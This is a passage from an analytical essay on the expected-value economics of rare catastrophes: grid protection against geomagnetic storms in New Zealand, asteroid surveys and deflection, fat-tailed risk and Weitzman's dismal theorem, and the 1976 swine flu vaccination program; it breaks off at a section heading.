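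The estimated losses in the main unprotected scenario are NZ$0.74, 0.76, 0.93 and 1.48 billion, or 0.2 to 0.41 percent of annual GDP. The real loss could easily lie outside that range. Input-output models assume that firms can't find substitutes or adapt, which tends to overstate the damage from longer outages. The estimates have also changed a lot since an earlier version of the paper, in which the worst case cost up to NZ$8.36 billion, more than twice the current figure, and the best ratio was 740 instead of 330.

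### The missing multiplication

The harm averted in each protected scenario is the loss in the main unprotected scenario minus the loss in the protected one. Dividing the harm averted by the cost gives the paper's ratios. The last column below, added here, is 1 divided by the ratio.

| Protection | Cost (NZ$ million) | Harm averted if the storm comes (NZ$ million) | Conditional benefit-cost ratio | Break-even probability |
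|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | 0.25 | 7–14 | 28–55 | 1.8–3.5% |
| Switching and islanding | 0.5 | 91–165 | 181–330 | 0.3–0.6% |
| The same plus 12 blocking devices | 24.75 | 408–851 | 16.5–34.4 | 2.9–6.1% |
| The same plus 34 blocking devices | 68.75 | 502–1,004 | 7.3–14.6 | 6.8–13.7% |

Oughton and colleagues describe these figures as returns on investment, writing that each dollar spent on the 12 devices "avoids approximately NZ$16.5–34.4 in GDP losses." That is true only if the storm happens. They leave a "probabilistic net present value framework" to later work, but the ordinary benefit-cost ratio is simply the ratio conditional on the storm multiplied by the chance that the storm comes while the protection still works. If that chance is 3 percent, the switching plan returns between 85 cents and $1.64 on the dollar, so it may or may not be worth its cost. At the same chance,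 switching with islanding returns $5 to $10.

The last step in the table, from 12 devices to 34, is a weak purchase. It costs another NZ$44 million and averts roughly NZ$90 to 150 million more in losses, so its conditional ratio is only 2.0 to 3.4 and its break-even probability is about 30 to 50 percent. The package of 34 looks acceptable, with a break-even probability of 7 to 14 percent, because the cheap measures and the best-placed devices make up for the weaker return on the other 22. Van Dantzig chose the dike height at which the last centimeter just paid for itself, and by the same rule Transpower should judge the extra 22 devices on their own.

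| Step | Extra cost (NZ$ million) | Extra harm averted (NZ$ million) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add islanding to the switching plan | 0.25 | 83–151 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Then add 12 devices | 24.25 | 318–686 | 3.5–7.6% |
| Then add 22 more | 44 | 90–150 | 29–49% |

The break-even range of 30 to 50 percent for the extra devices may be too low. Part of their estimated benefit comes from the paper's assumption that engineers would restore power a day sooner with all 34 devices than with 12. The cost may also be underestimated. The budget covers 22 extra devices, but the paper lists 34 newly blocked transformers, 12 of them at hydroelectric stations. If each needs its own NZ$2 million device, the extra devices would cost NZ$68 million and break even at roughly 45 to 75 percent.

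Islanding has a similar problem at the other end of the scale. The NZ$500,000 pays for seven engineers to work for eight weeks. But the island, which joins the country's aluminum smelter to a nearby hydroelectric station, depends on an agreement to block two transformers at the smelter's substation. If that requires buying two devices, the cost rises to NZ$4.5 million, the ratio drops to between 20 and 37, and the break-even probability rises to between 3 and 5 percent. The calculation is the same whether Transpower or the smelter pays.

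### How likely is the storm?

Researchers usually measure these storms with the Dst index, which records how much a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). The Quebec storm of 1989 reached −589 nT, the most extreme value since the hourly series began. The storm of 1859, known as the Carrington event, predates the index, but most researchers now estimate that it reached about −850 nT.

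The best-known estimate comes from Pete Riley's *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), which gave a storm of that size about a 12 percent chance of occurring in the following decade. Riley assumed that the frequency of storms falls as a power of their size and extended that relationship beyond the recorded storms. Later estimates are mostly lower, and this assumption is the main reason for the difference.

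David Roodman, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, illustrates how much the choice of distribution matters, using storms stronger than 100 nT (ignoring the minus sign). If their strength follows an exponential distribution, the share above a given strength might halve with every additional 100 nT, so that fewer than 1 percent exceed 800 nT. If it follows a power law, the share might halve with every doubling of strength, so that 12.5 percent exceed 800 nT. Both curves put half of these storms below 200 nT, where most of the data are.

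Roodman repeated Riley's method on the storms of 1957 to 2014 and got a 17.6 percent chance of a Carrington-size storm per decade. He then fitted a more flexible family of curves, which includes power laws, exponentials and distributions with a hard upper limit. This matched the strongest storms better and gave 0.33 percent per decade, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 4 percent. Roodman thought the central figure looked a little low, because a Carrington-size storm did occur in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, and that rate implies only about a 7 percent chance of one.

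In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) also fitted two curves. A power law gave a chance of 10.3 percent per decade, and a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, gave 3.0 percent. The intervals overlap widely, at 0.9 to 18.7 percent and 0.6 to 9.0 percent. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index*, a 2024 statistical analysis of the same decades of data, puts the worst possible storm at about −851 nT, almost exactly the usual figure for the 1859 storm.

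Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, found that strong storms cluster, so a long quiet spell makes another one less likely in the near future. Given that no Carrington-sized storm had struck since 1859, they estimated a 0.92 percent chance of one in the decade from 2018. Their estimate depends heavily on the strength assumed for the Carrington event. For a storm of −1,760 nT, the figure from an older reconstruction, their estimate falls to 0.0005 percent, while Riley's falls only to 1.5 percent.

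Using a longer record makes the estimate depend less on the shape of the tail. Chapman, Horne and Watkins (2020) did this in *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles*, with a cruder magnetic index that covers 14 of the sun's roughly 11-year cycles instead of five. They estimated that a storm of about −809 nT comes once in 151 years, or a 6.4 percent chance per decade. One Carrington event in the past century and a half suggests a similar rate, though a single event is weak evidence.

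These estimates supply the missing input to the New Zealand calculation. The table gives the resulting benefit-cost ratios, assuming that the switching plan and the island stay usable for ten years before changes to the grid make them obsolete, and that the devices last 30 years. It uses the paper's costs and applies no discounting.

| Estimate | Chance per decade | Switching plan | Switching and islanding | First 12 devices | Next 22 devices |
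|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, power law | 12% | 3.4–6.6 | 22–40 | 4.2–9.0 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Chapman and colleagues | 6.4% | 1.8–3.5 | 12–21 | 2.4–5.1 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 0.8–1.6 | 5.4–9.9 | 1.1–2.5 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.92% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.7–3.0 | 0.4–0.8 | below 0.1 |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.33% | 0.1–0.2 | 0.6–1.1 | 0.1–0.3 | below 0.1 |

The expected benefit of switching with islanding exceeds its cost on every estimate except the lowest, where it roughly breaks even. The extra 22 devices cost more than their expected benefit on nearly every estimate. For the switching plan alone and for the first 12 devices, the result depends on which curve is used. Discounting at 3 percent a year would reduce the figures for the devices by about another third, because the storm they guard against would come, on average, midway through their life.

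### A global index and a local grid

These probabilities don't exactly apply to the storm that Oughton and colleagues priced. A grid responds to how fast the magnetic field changes overhead, which the Dst index does not measure, so the Otago team defined its extreme storm by a peak change of 4,000 nT per minute. That is the upper end of the 95 percent range for a once-in-a-century storm at British latitudes, which are magnetically similar to New Zealand's. A once-in-a-century storm has a 9.6 percent chance of occurring in any decade, and the team's storm is probably rarer because its peak is at the top of the range for such storms.

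But a storm can be unremarkable globally and still bad for a particular grid. Smith, Rodger and colleagues (2026), in *Large, long-lasting mid-latitude geomagnetically induced currents during a moderate geomagnetic storm*, describe a disturbance that affected the ground for 90 minutes during a storm that would not have stood out in the usual indices. Even the magnetic field's rate of change tracked the currents only loosely. Estimates based on the Dst index can therefore miss some of the events a grid operator should care about, and those events are more frequent than Carrington-size storms.

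The length of the outage is also uncertain. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Transpower would switch off parts of the system for up to 36 hours in an extreme storm, and the Otago team's simulated storms last between one day and a day and a half. Oughton and colleagues assume three days without power before restoration begins. If the real outage were half as long, the losses would roughly halve and every break-even probability would double.

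The largest omission makes islanding look less valuable than it is, because islanding is a good bet mainly for protecting the aluminum smelter. If the smelter loses power for more than about four hours, the metal in its pots solidifies. Oughton and colleagues estimate that replacing the equipment would cost about NZ$500 million and that net lost income would add NZ$165 to 440 million, but they leave both out of their ratios. An island that kept the smelter running would avert several times as much harm as those ratios include. If only the equipment is counted, switching with islanding would break even at a storm probability below 0.1 percent, or at about 0.7 to 0.8 percent if it needs the two extra devices.

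### One percent of a large number

The switching plan costs so little that its benefit-cost ratio looks solid even if a storm is somewhat less likely than assumed. The weak part of the estimate is the share of losses the plan averts. In the main unprotected scenario, the country loses NZ$0.74 to 1.48 billion, and the plan reduces that by NZ$7 to 14 million, or about 1 percent. The paper rounds the two demand-side losses to the nearest ten million dollars, and at that precision they are the same with or without the plan.

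Some errors in the model cancel out when one loss is subtracted from the other, and others only scale the difference. If outages cost the economy twice as much as the team assumes, both losses double and so does the difference. But an error in which substations fail neither cancels nor scales so simply. The model disconnects a substation at 500 amperes but not at 499, so it counts a benefit from moderately lower currents across the network only where they bring a substation below the threshold. With slightly different currents or a slightly different threshold, the plan might save several more substations or none, and its benefit could be several times larger or close to zero.

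The threshold is a judgment about how much current a transformer can withstand. Transpower's engineers gave the Otago team its original danger levels, which were for new transformers, but the ones in service are older. If aging transformers fail at lower currents, the plan could be protecting substations that the model doesn't count as protected.

The NZ$250,000 price is also incomplete, because it covers four weeks of engineering but not the years of publicly funded research and the network of current sensors, which Transpower began reporting from in 2001, that the engineers relied on. New Zealand has already paid for these, so their cost shouldn't affect whether it keeps the plan, but a country without the research would have to include that cost.

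### What happened in May 2024

On May 10, 2024, the first of about six solar eruptions reached the Earth and started the Gannon storm. Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its effects on New Zealand's grid in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm*. Early in the storm, a transformer at South Dunedin tripped, probably because of an old sulfur deposit rather than the storm. It was one of only three in the city that gave storm current a path to the ground, so its loss sent more current to the nearby Halfway Bush substation.

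Transpower's operators switched off the South Island lines on their list in about ten minutes. Three hours later, when American forecasters raised the storm's rating to the highest category, the operators also switched off the listed lines in the North Island. Transpower (2024) reported no effect on the electricity supply.

The current measured at one Halfway Bush transformer reached 113 amperes, the largest on record in New Zealand. The researchers ran their comparison on another transformer in the same substation. Its measured peak was 99 amperes.

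| Halfway Bush transformer 3, modeled peak | South Dunedin transformer in service | South Dunedin transformer out |
|---|---|---|
| With the switching plan | 51 amperes | 102 amperes (what happened) |
| Without it | 140 amperes | 200 amperes |

At the most exposed substation, the model estimated a current of 102 amperes with the plan and 200 without it. The measured current was 99 amperes, close to the first estimate, which is a reason to trust the second. The plan therefore halved the current there, but it had less effect elsewhere. Currents fell at 30 of the 91 earthed substations, by 18 percent on average, rose slightly at 14, and did not change at 47. The model performed poorly at Invercargill, in the far south, for reasons the team has not yet found.

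This is good evidence that operators can carry out the plan in time and that it lowers currents where they are highest. It is much weaker evidence that the plan saves money. In Oughton and colleagues' model, a transformer drops out at 250 amperes, so neither 99 nor 200 amperes would have caused a blackout, and the plan would have averted no loss. The 2024 storm was only about a tenth as strong as the one whose cost they estimated. Yet the storm that ruined the Dunedin transformer in 2001 was weaker than the 2024 storm, with a peak field change of 191 nT per minute at the national observatory, against 321 in 2024. The plan may therefore well have saved a transformer in 2024, though nobody can identify one that it saved.

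Storms of this kind are also far more common than Carrington events. Mac Manus and colleagues cite one estimate that a storm as strong as Gannon occurs about once every 12.5 years. Yet Gannon exceeded the level that North American regulators' formula gives for a once-in-a-century storm at that latitude, about 310 nT per minute, which suggests that the formula's level is too low. An industry awards profile from July 2026 credits the response system with helping the grid through several storms in two years. The published ratios count only the benefit in one extreme storm. If a Gannon-size storm had a one-in-ten chance of destroying a NZ$5 million transformer without the plan and no chance with it, then, given a 55 percent chance of at least one such storm in ten years, the plan would avert an expected NZ$275,000 of damage over that period. That is slightly more than the plan cost, even without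 counting its benefit in a storm like that of 1859.

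## Asteroid surveys: when the rarest events carry much of the expected loss

Grid operators have to extrapolate beyond almost every storm on record to estimate how often a Carrington-size one will occur. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts more easily, because telescopes can count the asteroids that might hit the Earth as they orbit the sun. The number of people an impact would kill is much less certain, and most of the expected deaths come from impacts so rare that nobody has recorded one.

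### From a count of asteroids to expected deaths

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) was the work of a panel of specialists. The agency was already looking for kilometer-wide asteroids and wanted to know whether to search for smaller ones. The panel described the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometers with one formula:

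N(>D) = 942 × D^(−2.354)

Each time the width is halved, the number of asteroids goes up about fivefold. Roughly a fifth of these asteroids have orbits that come within 7.5 million kilometers of the Earth's, and each of those has about an 8 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any given year. An asteroid at least a kilometer wide therefore hits about once every half a million years. One between 50 and 100 meters wide, barely big enough to get through the atmosphere, hits about once every thousand years.

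Multiplying the frequency of each size by the average number of deaths gives the expected deaths a year. Four of the panel's size classes, leaving out tsunamis, show the pattern:

| Width | Strikes once in | Average deaths per strike | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4,800 years | 34,000 | 7 |
| 1.3 km | 1.9 million years | 2.7 million | 1.4 |
| 1.6 km | 3.3 million years | 600 million | 184 |
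| 10 km | 250 million years | 5.4 billion | 21 |

Asteroids 1.6 kilometers across are nearly 700 times as rare as 100-meter ones but account for 26 times as many expected deaths. The death figures are averages that include strikes on oceans and deserts, most of which would kill nobody.

The average death toll jumps more than 200-fold as asteroid size increases from 1.3 to 1.6 kilometers. The panel assumed that asteroids above a threshold in this range disrupt the global climate, killing 10 percent of humanity at 1.6 kilometers and 90 percent at 10 kilometers, about the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs. The threshold is a judgment, because nobody has observed such an impact. When the panel raised or lowered the threshold's impact energy by a factor of four, the expected deaths from global effects ranged from 322 to 3,065 a year, with a central estimate of 1,011. The severity is therefore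 less certain than the probability in this estimate.

### What finding the big ones changed

NASA was then partway through a search that aimed to find 90 percent of the kilometer-wide asteroids by the end of 2008. The panel compared the expected loss before any search with what would remain in 2008. Grouping its size classes gives these totals:

| Width | People affected a year, before any search | Remaining in 2008 |
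|---|---|---|
| Under 140 m | 40 | 40 |
| 140 m to 0.9 km | 176 | 158 |
| Over 0.9 km | 1,038 | 96 |
| All sizes | 1,254 | 295 |

Tsunamis account for 156 of the remaining 295 expected deaths a year. The panel counted everyone living in the flooded area as a stand-in for property damage, but expected perhaps a tenth of them to die. Counting only those tsunami deaths lowers the total to about 155 a year, of which 88 come from impacts with global effects.

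Expected deaths from global effects fell from 1,011 to 88 because astronomers found the big asteroids and calculated that they would miss, not because the search saved anyone. Before the search, the panel's frequencies implied a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that an asteroid big enough to disrupt the climate would strike within a century. The search would almost certainly show that there had been no danger. Its whole benefit lay in the unlikely case that such an asteroid was coming, when astronomers would probably have found it decades ahead.

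Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, used better damage models and estimated that a risk of about 180 casualties a year would remain in 2023. They attributed 95 percent of this risk to global effects, 5 percent to smaller impacts on land and almost none to tsunamis, which had made up more than half of the earlier estimate. The total changed by less than a factor of two from that estimate, but the main source of the risk moved from mid-size asteroids back to the largest ones still undiscovered.

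### What a search costs and returns

To compare deaths with dollars, NASA's panel used a value of a statistical life of $1.6 million. This was the American value at the time, about $7 million, scaled down to the world's average income. It added $98,000 per person for lost infrastructure. At those prices, the expected loss remaining in 2008 was about $500 million a year. The panel then separated two benefits of a search:

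yearly benefit of cataloging = C × (people + infrastructure)

yearly benefit of warning = W × (1 − C) × people

C is the share of asteroids in a size class that astronomers have cataloged, and W is the chance of spotting an uncataloged one days to months before it hits. "People" and "infrastructure" are the expected yearly losses of each kind. The second formula omits infrastructure because a late warning gives people time to leave but can't save their buildings.

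Nearly every telescope the panel considered would repay its cost within a year of starting work. A one-meter telescope in Hawaii would cost $31.6 million, including ten years of operation, and return 131 times that over the ten years. A one-meter space telescope in an orbit like that of Venus would cost $327.8 million and return 13 times its cost. Both have high average returns, but the space telescope costs $296 million more and adds only about $217 million of benefit in the first ten years, or 73 cents per extra dollar. Over 20 years the extra money returns $5.50 per dollar, and over 100 years about $44. The case for the space telescope therefore depends on benefits that arrive after it has stopped working, because its catalog of asteroids remains useful.

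The estimated return depends heavily on the discount rate. The panel's spreadsheet adjusted future benefits for inflation but did not discount them further. On that basis, the space telescope would return 141 times its cost over 100 years, compared with about 44 times at a discount rate of 3 percent.

The panel also assumed that engineers could deflect any asteroid found on a collision course, and it did not count the cost of doing so. It therefore treated all the harm from cataloged asteroids as averted, although nobody had yet deflected one. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a body about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes, showing that a collision can move an asteroid of that size. A kilometer-wide asteroid of the same density would have about 240 times the mass.

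NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a telescope that will search in infrared light, which makes dark asteroids easier to see. In July 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported a full cost of $1.595 billion and a committed launch date of June 2028. The 2003 panel had expected to reach a similar goal for $236 million to $397 million, before inflation. It had ruled out infrared because suitable detectors and coolers were not ready. Detector faults have since used up some of the spare time in NEO Surveyor's schedule. GAO also reported low cost reserves, problems with a new test chamber and a possible need for three sets of observations per asteroid instead of two. The project was still within the budget and schedule NASA set in 2022, and in January 2026 NASA reported a lower, preliminary cost estimate. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

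The project still looks worthwhile at the higher price. Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining expected loss at $757 million a year, or about 180 casualties. They thought a good search would reduce this to fewer than 80 casualties a year, a benefit of roughly $420 million annually. A telescope that achieved this alone would repay its $1.6 billion cost about four years after completing its catalog. But other telescopes, such as the Rubin Observatory in Chile, would find some of the same asteroids, and a deflection might fail. If each of these halves the benefit, repayment takes about 15 years.

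### The value of information

A survey does not move any asteroids. It helps only if someone would act differently because of what it finds. The standard measure of this is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Here, a is the action, θ is the unknown fact and U is the value of the outcome. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best action. In the second, they have to pick one action for all possible values of θ.

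Suppose an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of hitting a city and doing $50 billion of damage, and a mission that would certainly deflect it costs $1 billion. Without more information, the government does better to wait, because the expected loss of $500 million is less than the cost of the mission. If it knew whether the asteroid would hit, it would pay for the mission only in the 1 percent of cases where it was needed, at an expected cost of $10 million. That knowledge is therefore worth $490 million. Its value falls to $240 million if the mission works only half the time, and to zero if no mission is possible and nobody can evacuate.

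A real survey is worth at most as much as perfect information. Calculating that limit requires putting lives and dollars on one scale. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids this by using cost-effectiveness instead. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) He asks how much research could cost without making each unit of risk reduction more expensive than it was before. Suppose the best project before the research costs $100 million and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Research then points to a project that costs $60 million and cuts it by two in a million. At the original price, that reduction would cost $200 million, so the research was worth up to the difference of $140 million.

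### How a probability should move

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 meters wide, named 2024 YR4. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1 percent in late January 2025 and reached 3.1 percent on February 18. By February 24, the estimate had fallen to 0.004 percent.

New observations can raise or lower the estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but on average they should leave it unchanged. Early observations leave an asteroid's future position uncertain along a long, thin band. If the Earth lies inside the band and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is the width of the Earth divided by the length of the band. If that chance is 1 percent, the band is 100 Earth-widths long. Suppose new observations cut the band to a third of that length. There is about a one-in-three chance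 that the Earth is still inside, in which case the estimate triples to 3 percent. Otherwise it drops to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 1 percent.

For any well-made probability estimate, the average of the possible next estimates has to equal the current one, because anyone who expected the estimate to rise should already have raised it. Of 100 asteroids that reach a 3 percent estimated chance of impact, about 97 should miss Earth, and for most of those the estimate will have kept rising until shortly before it fell sharply.

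By NASA's 2003 figures, an asteroid of this size kills about 11,000 people on average, so the expected toll was about 340 deaths at the peak and less than one a week later. With the invented costs above, a government forced to decide at the peak should have launched the mission, since 3.1 percent of $50 billion is more than $1 billion. But astronomers could keep watching for several more weeks, and the asteroid would come back into view in 2028, four years before the possible impact, so waiting had little downside and could save $1 billion.

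### Matheny's price for a year of life

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny put the chance of an extinction-level impact at about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million over the century. He assumed that spending $20 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids would halve the century's risk. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, extinction would mean losing 16 quadrillion years of life. Reducing the risk by 1 in 2 million would therefore save an expected 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year of life.

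Almost all of these years belong to people who have not been born. The table below repeats the calculation for narrower groups. It assumes 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live.

| Whose lives count | Expected years of life saved | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone for the next 1.6 million years | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| Everyone alive when the asteroid hits | 160,000 | $125,000 |
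| Everyone alive today | 32,000 | $625,000 |

People alive today lose less than the people alive at the time of the impact because the asteroid may hit after they have died. If each has 40 years left, only an impact in the next 40 years can harm them, and it would take an average of 20 years from each.

Matheny's figure is 10 to 20 times better than Coefficient Giving's bar of $25 to $50 for a healthy year of life. For people alive today alone, the cost is more than 10,000 times that bar. Discounting has nearly the same effect as leaving out future generations, because at 3 percent a year, 1.6 million years of human life count as about 33. Matheny therefore did not discount. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) does not either, arguing that the usual rates are far higher than the yearly risks and so give the future too little weight.

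Counting only extinction understates the project's benefit to people alive today, because smaller impacts would also kill many of them. Before any search, global effects accounted for about 1,000 expected deaths a year, while extinction-level impacts accounted for about 80. Using the larger number lowers the cost per year of their lives saved from $625,000 to about $50,000.

The 1-in-100-million probability causes the opposite error. Such asteroids strike at roughly that rate over geological time, but astronomers can rule out a collision this century for each one they find. NASA's panel expected them to have found essentially every near-Earth asteroid wider than 3 kilometers by 2008. Most of the remaining extinction risk would then come from comets from the outer solar system, and the panel put the chance of being hit by one 8 to 10 kilometers wide at about 2 in 10 billion a year. At that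 probability, Matheny's $2.50 rises to about $130, which is above Coefficient Giving's bar. Halving the risk would also be harder, because a comet may give only months of warning.

### When the average is finite

Asteroids follow a power law, the simplest kind of fat tail. In a power law, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

for every x above a minimum x₀. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Each time the loss grows tenfold, its probability falls by a factor of 10^α. A tenfold range of losses therefore adds 10^(1 − α) times as much to the average as the range below it. If α is above 1, these contributions shrink and the average is α × x₀ / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, they never shrink and the average is infinite.

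The tail index for asteroid impacts can be above or below 1, depending on whether impacts are measured by energy or by area destroyed. The number of asteroids above a given width falls with the 2.354th power of that width, while their energy rises with its cube, so energy has a tail index of 2.354 / 3, or about 0.78. Because this is below 1, the average energy of an impact would be infinite if asteroids could be of any size. The area a blast destroys rises roughly with the square of the width, which gives a tail index of about 1.18 and a finite average.

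In reality both averages are finite, because there is a largest near-Earth asteroid and a disaster's death toll can't exceed the world's population. But when α is below 1, the average depends heavily on the upper limit, and a record of ordinary years gives almost no information about that limit.

### The dismal theorem

A limit on deaths does not limit how much weight an economist gives them. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman considered how much consumption society should give up today to have one more certain unit in the future. If C is future consumption relative to today's, the answer is

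β × E[C^(−η)]

where β is a discount for time and η is the same measure of risk aversion as in the utility function for the water-plant town. As C approaches zero, an extra unit becomes infinitely valuable.

If y is the logarithm of C, then C^(−η) equals e^(−ηy). When y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, the expectation is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite. But, as Weitzman pointed out, nobody knows σ. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, and averaging over its possible values gives y a distribution with a power-law tail. As y goes toward minus infinity, its probability then falls like a power of y while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expectation is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expectation stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

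Weitzman's "dismal theorem" places a floor under consumption, at a level that depends on how much society values survival. As the floor approaches zero, the amount society should give up grows without limit. The theorem requires that marginal utility rise without bound as consumption nears zero, that the tail be fat enough for this rise to outweigh the shrinking probabilities, and that the floor not be fixed above zero.

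In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus replied with the example of an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero if it hit. Under the kind of utility function the theorem assumes, with high enough risk aversion, a society should spend almost everything it has to deflect the asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. Nordhaus took this as evidence against the utility function rather than a reason to spend the money. The infinite result disappears if marginal utility stops rising at some point as consumption falls, or if consumption can't fall to zero.

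The floor on consumption can greatly change the result. Suppose people who now consume $30 a day face a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and η is 2. If the disaster would leave them with $1.50 a day, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth 400 times as much to them as it is now, and the risk would add only 0.04 percent to the value of a guaranteed future unit. If it would leave them with a third of a cent a day, the risk would make that unit about 80 times as valuable. Nobody can live on that little, so the larger figure is an artifact of the formula.

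Robert Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once marginal utility has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, because moderately bad outcomes also count. We can't tell from the data which kind of tail is right, since the two differ mainly where there are no observations.

Weitzman replied in 2011 that nobody should take the infinity literally, but that if an economist removes it with a floor, the result depends on where the floor is set. This reply is fair because, although Nordhaus and Pindyck show that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending, Weitzman shows that a finite answer may be little more than a guess about the worst case.

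### Does the probability fall faster than the value rises?

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Weitzman's. Following an argument by Carl Shulman, he assumes that the long-run benefit of saving a life is proportional to r, the population before the catastrophe divided by the population after it. If only a thousandth of the population survives, saving one person speeds up humanity's recovery and growth a thousand times as much as it would in normal times. But he also assumes that r follows a power law, with a probability density proportional to r^(−α − 1). The benefit multiplied by this density is proportional to r^(−α), so for any positive α it falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

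Grilo estimates α from a forecasting tournament. The best generalist forecasters gave a 9.05 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1 percent chance that one would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. These figures imply an α of 0.153. By Grilo's measure, the expected value of saving a life in a catastrophe that leaves a thousandth of the population alive is then 35 percent of what it is in normal times.

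His comparison of catastrophes is weak because it relies on a density, which gives the probability per unit of r. A unit of r covers very different ranges of severity at the two ends of the scale. Going from 1 to 2 covers every catastrophe that kills up to half of humanity, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 covers a very narrow range of very severe ones. A project such as a food reserve or a shelter works over a range of catastrophes, so the total over that range matters. Each tenfold range of r contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much as the one before. With α at 0.153, that factor is seven, so the worst catastrophes make up most of the total.

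Grilo's conclusion holds for a tenfold range only if α is above 1, which is also the condition for a finite average. War deaths, his example, meet this condition, with an α of about 1.6. By his measure, spending to prevent deaths in wars 1,000 times as deadly should be 0.0016 percent as large. Comparing proportional ranges raises that to 1.6 percent, which still favors spending on smaller wars. For catastrophes in general, keeping the 9.05 percent figure, α reaches 1 only if the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that leaves fewer than 5,000 survivors is below about 1 in 20 million. Grilo estimates that chance at 1 in 1,000, mostly because of advanced AI.

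He also assumes that saving a life costs the same in every catastrophe. If the cost rose more than sevenfold from each tenfold range to the next, his conclusion would hold even at an α of 0.153. Costs could rise that fast for a project that depends on working roads and factories, but this is less likely for food stored near the people who would eat it.

One commenter objected to the power law because the largest disasters may cause harm through a mechanism that is absent from smaller ones. Grilo replied that the most extreme wars and solar storms are less likely than a power law predicts. Asteroids support the commenter's objection. In NASA's estimates, deaths rise smoothly with asteroid size up to 1.3 kilometers, then jump more than 200-fold by 1.6 kilometers, as climate damage replaces the blast as the main cause of death. A curve fitted to the smaller impacts would miss most of the expected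 deaths.

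## The 1976 swine flu vaccinations: when protection does harm of its own

An asteroid survey that finds nothing dangerous costs only money, but a vaccine can injure a few of the healthy people who receive it, whether or not the disease ever comes. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu that never spread. An expected-value calculation for that decision has to include the harm done by the vaccine itself and compare acting now with waiting.

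### From Fort Dix to the White House

The flu appeared in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the base's population at about 19,000, roughly a third of them new recruits. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu, which normally infects pigs. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it.

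This worried the CDC because experts linked a similar virus to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and because few people under 50 would have antibodies. But health officials searched other army camps, the rest of New Jersey and foreign countries, and found no further spread between people.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next at the request of a later health secretary. The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Most thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not tell each other their estimates. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic was very likely. Few expected anything as severe as 1918, since doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu.

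By March 13, 1976, the CDC's director, David Sencer, had written a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. No new evidence had emerged since March 10.

President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24, and Congress voted $135 million for it. Officials hoped to start vaccinating in July, but the manufacturers could not get liability insurance and refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress passed a law to protect them. Vaccinations began on October 1. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

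In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. More reports followed, and the government suspended the program on December 16. The first analyses suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times as likely, but *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a later modeling study, gives the preliminary figure as about seven times. Either way, the risk was small, about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death.

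### Adding the harm to the formula

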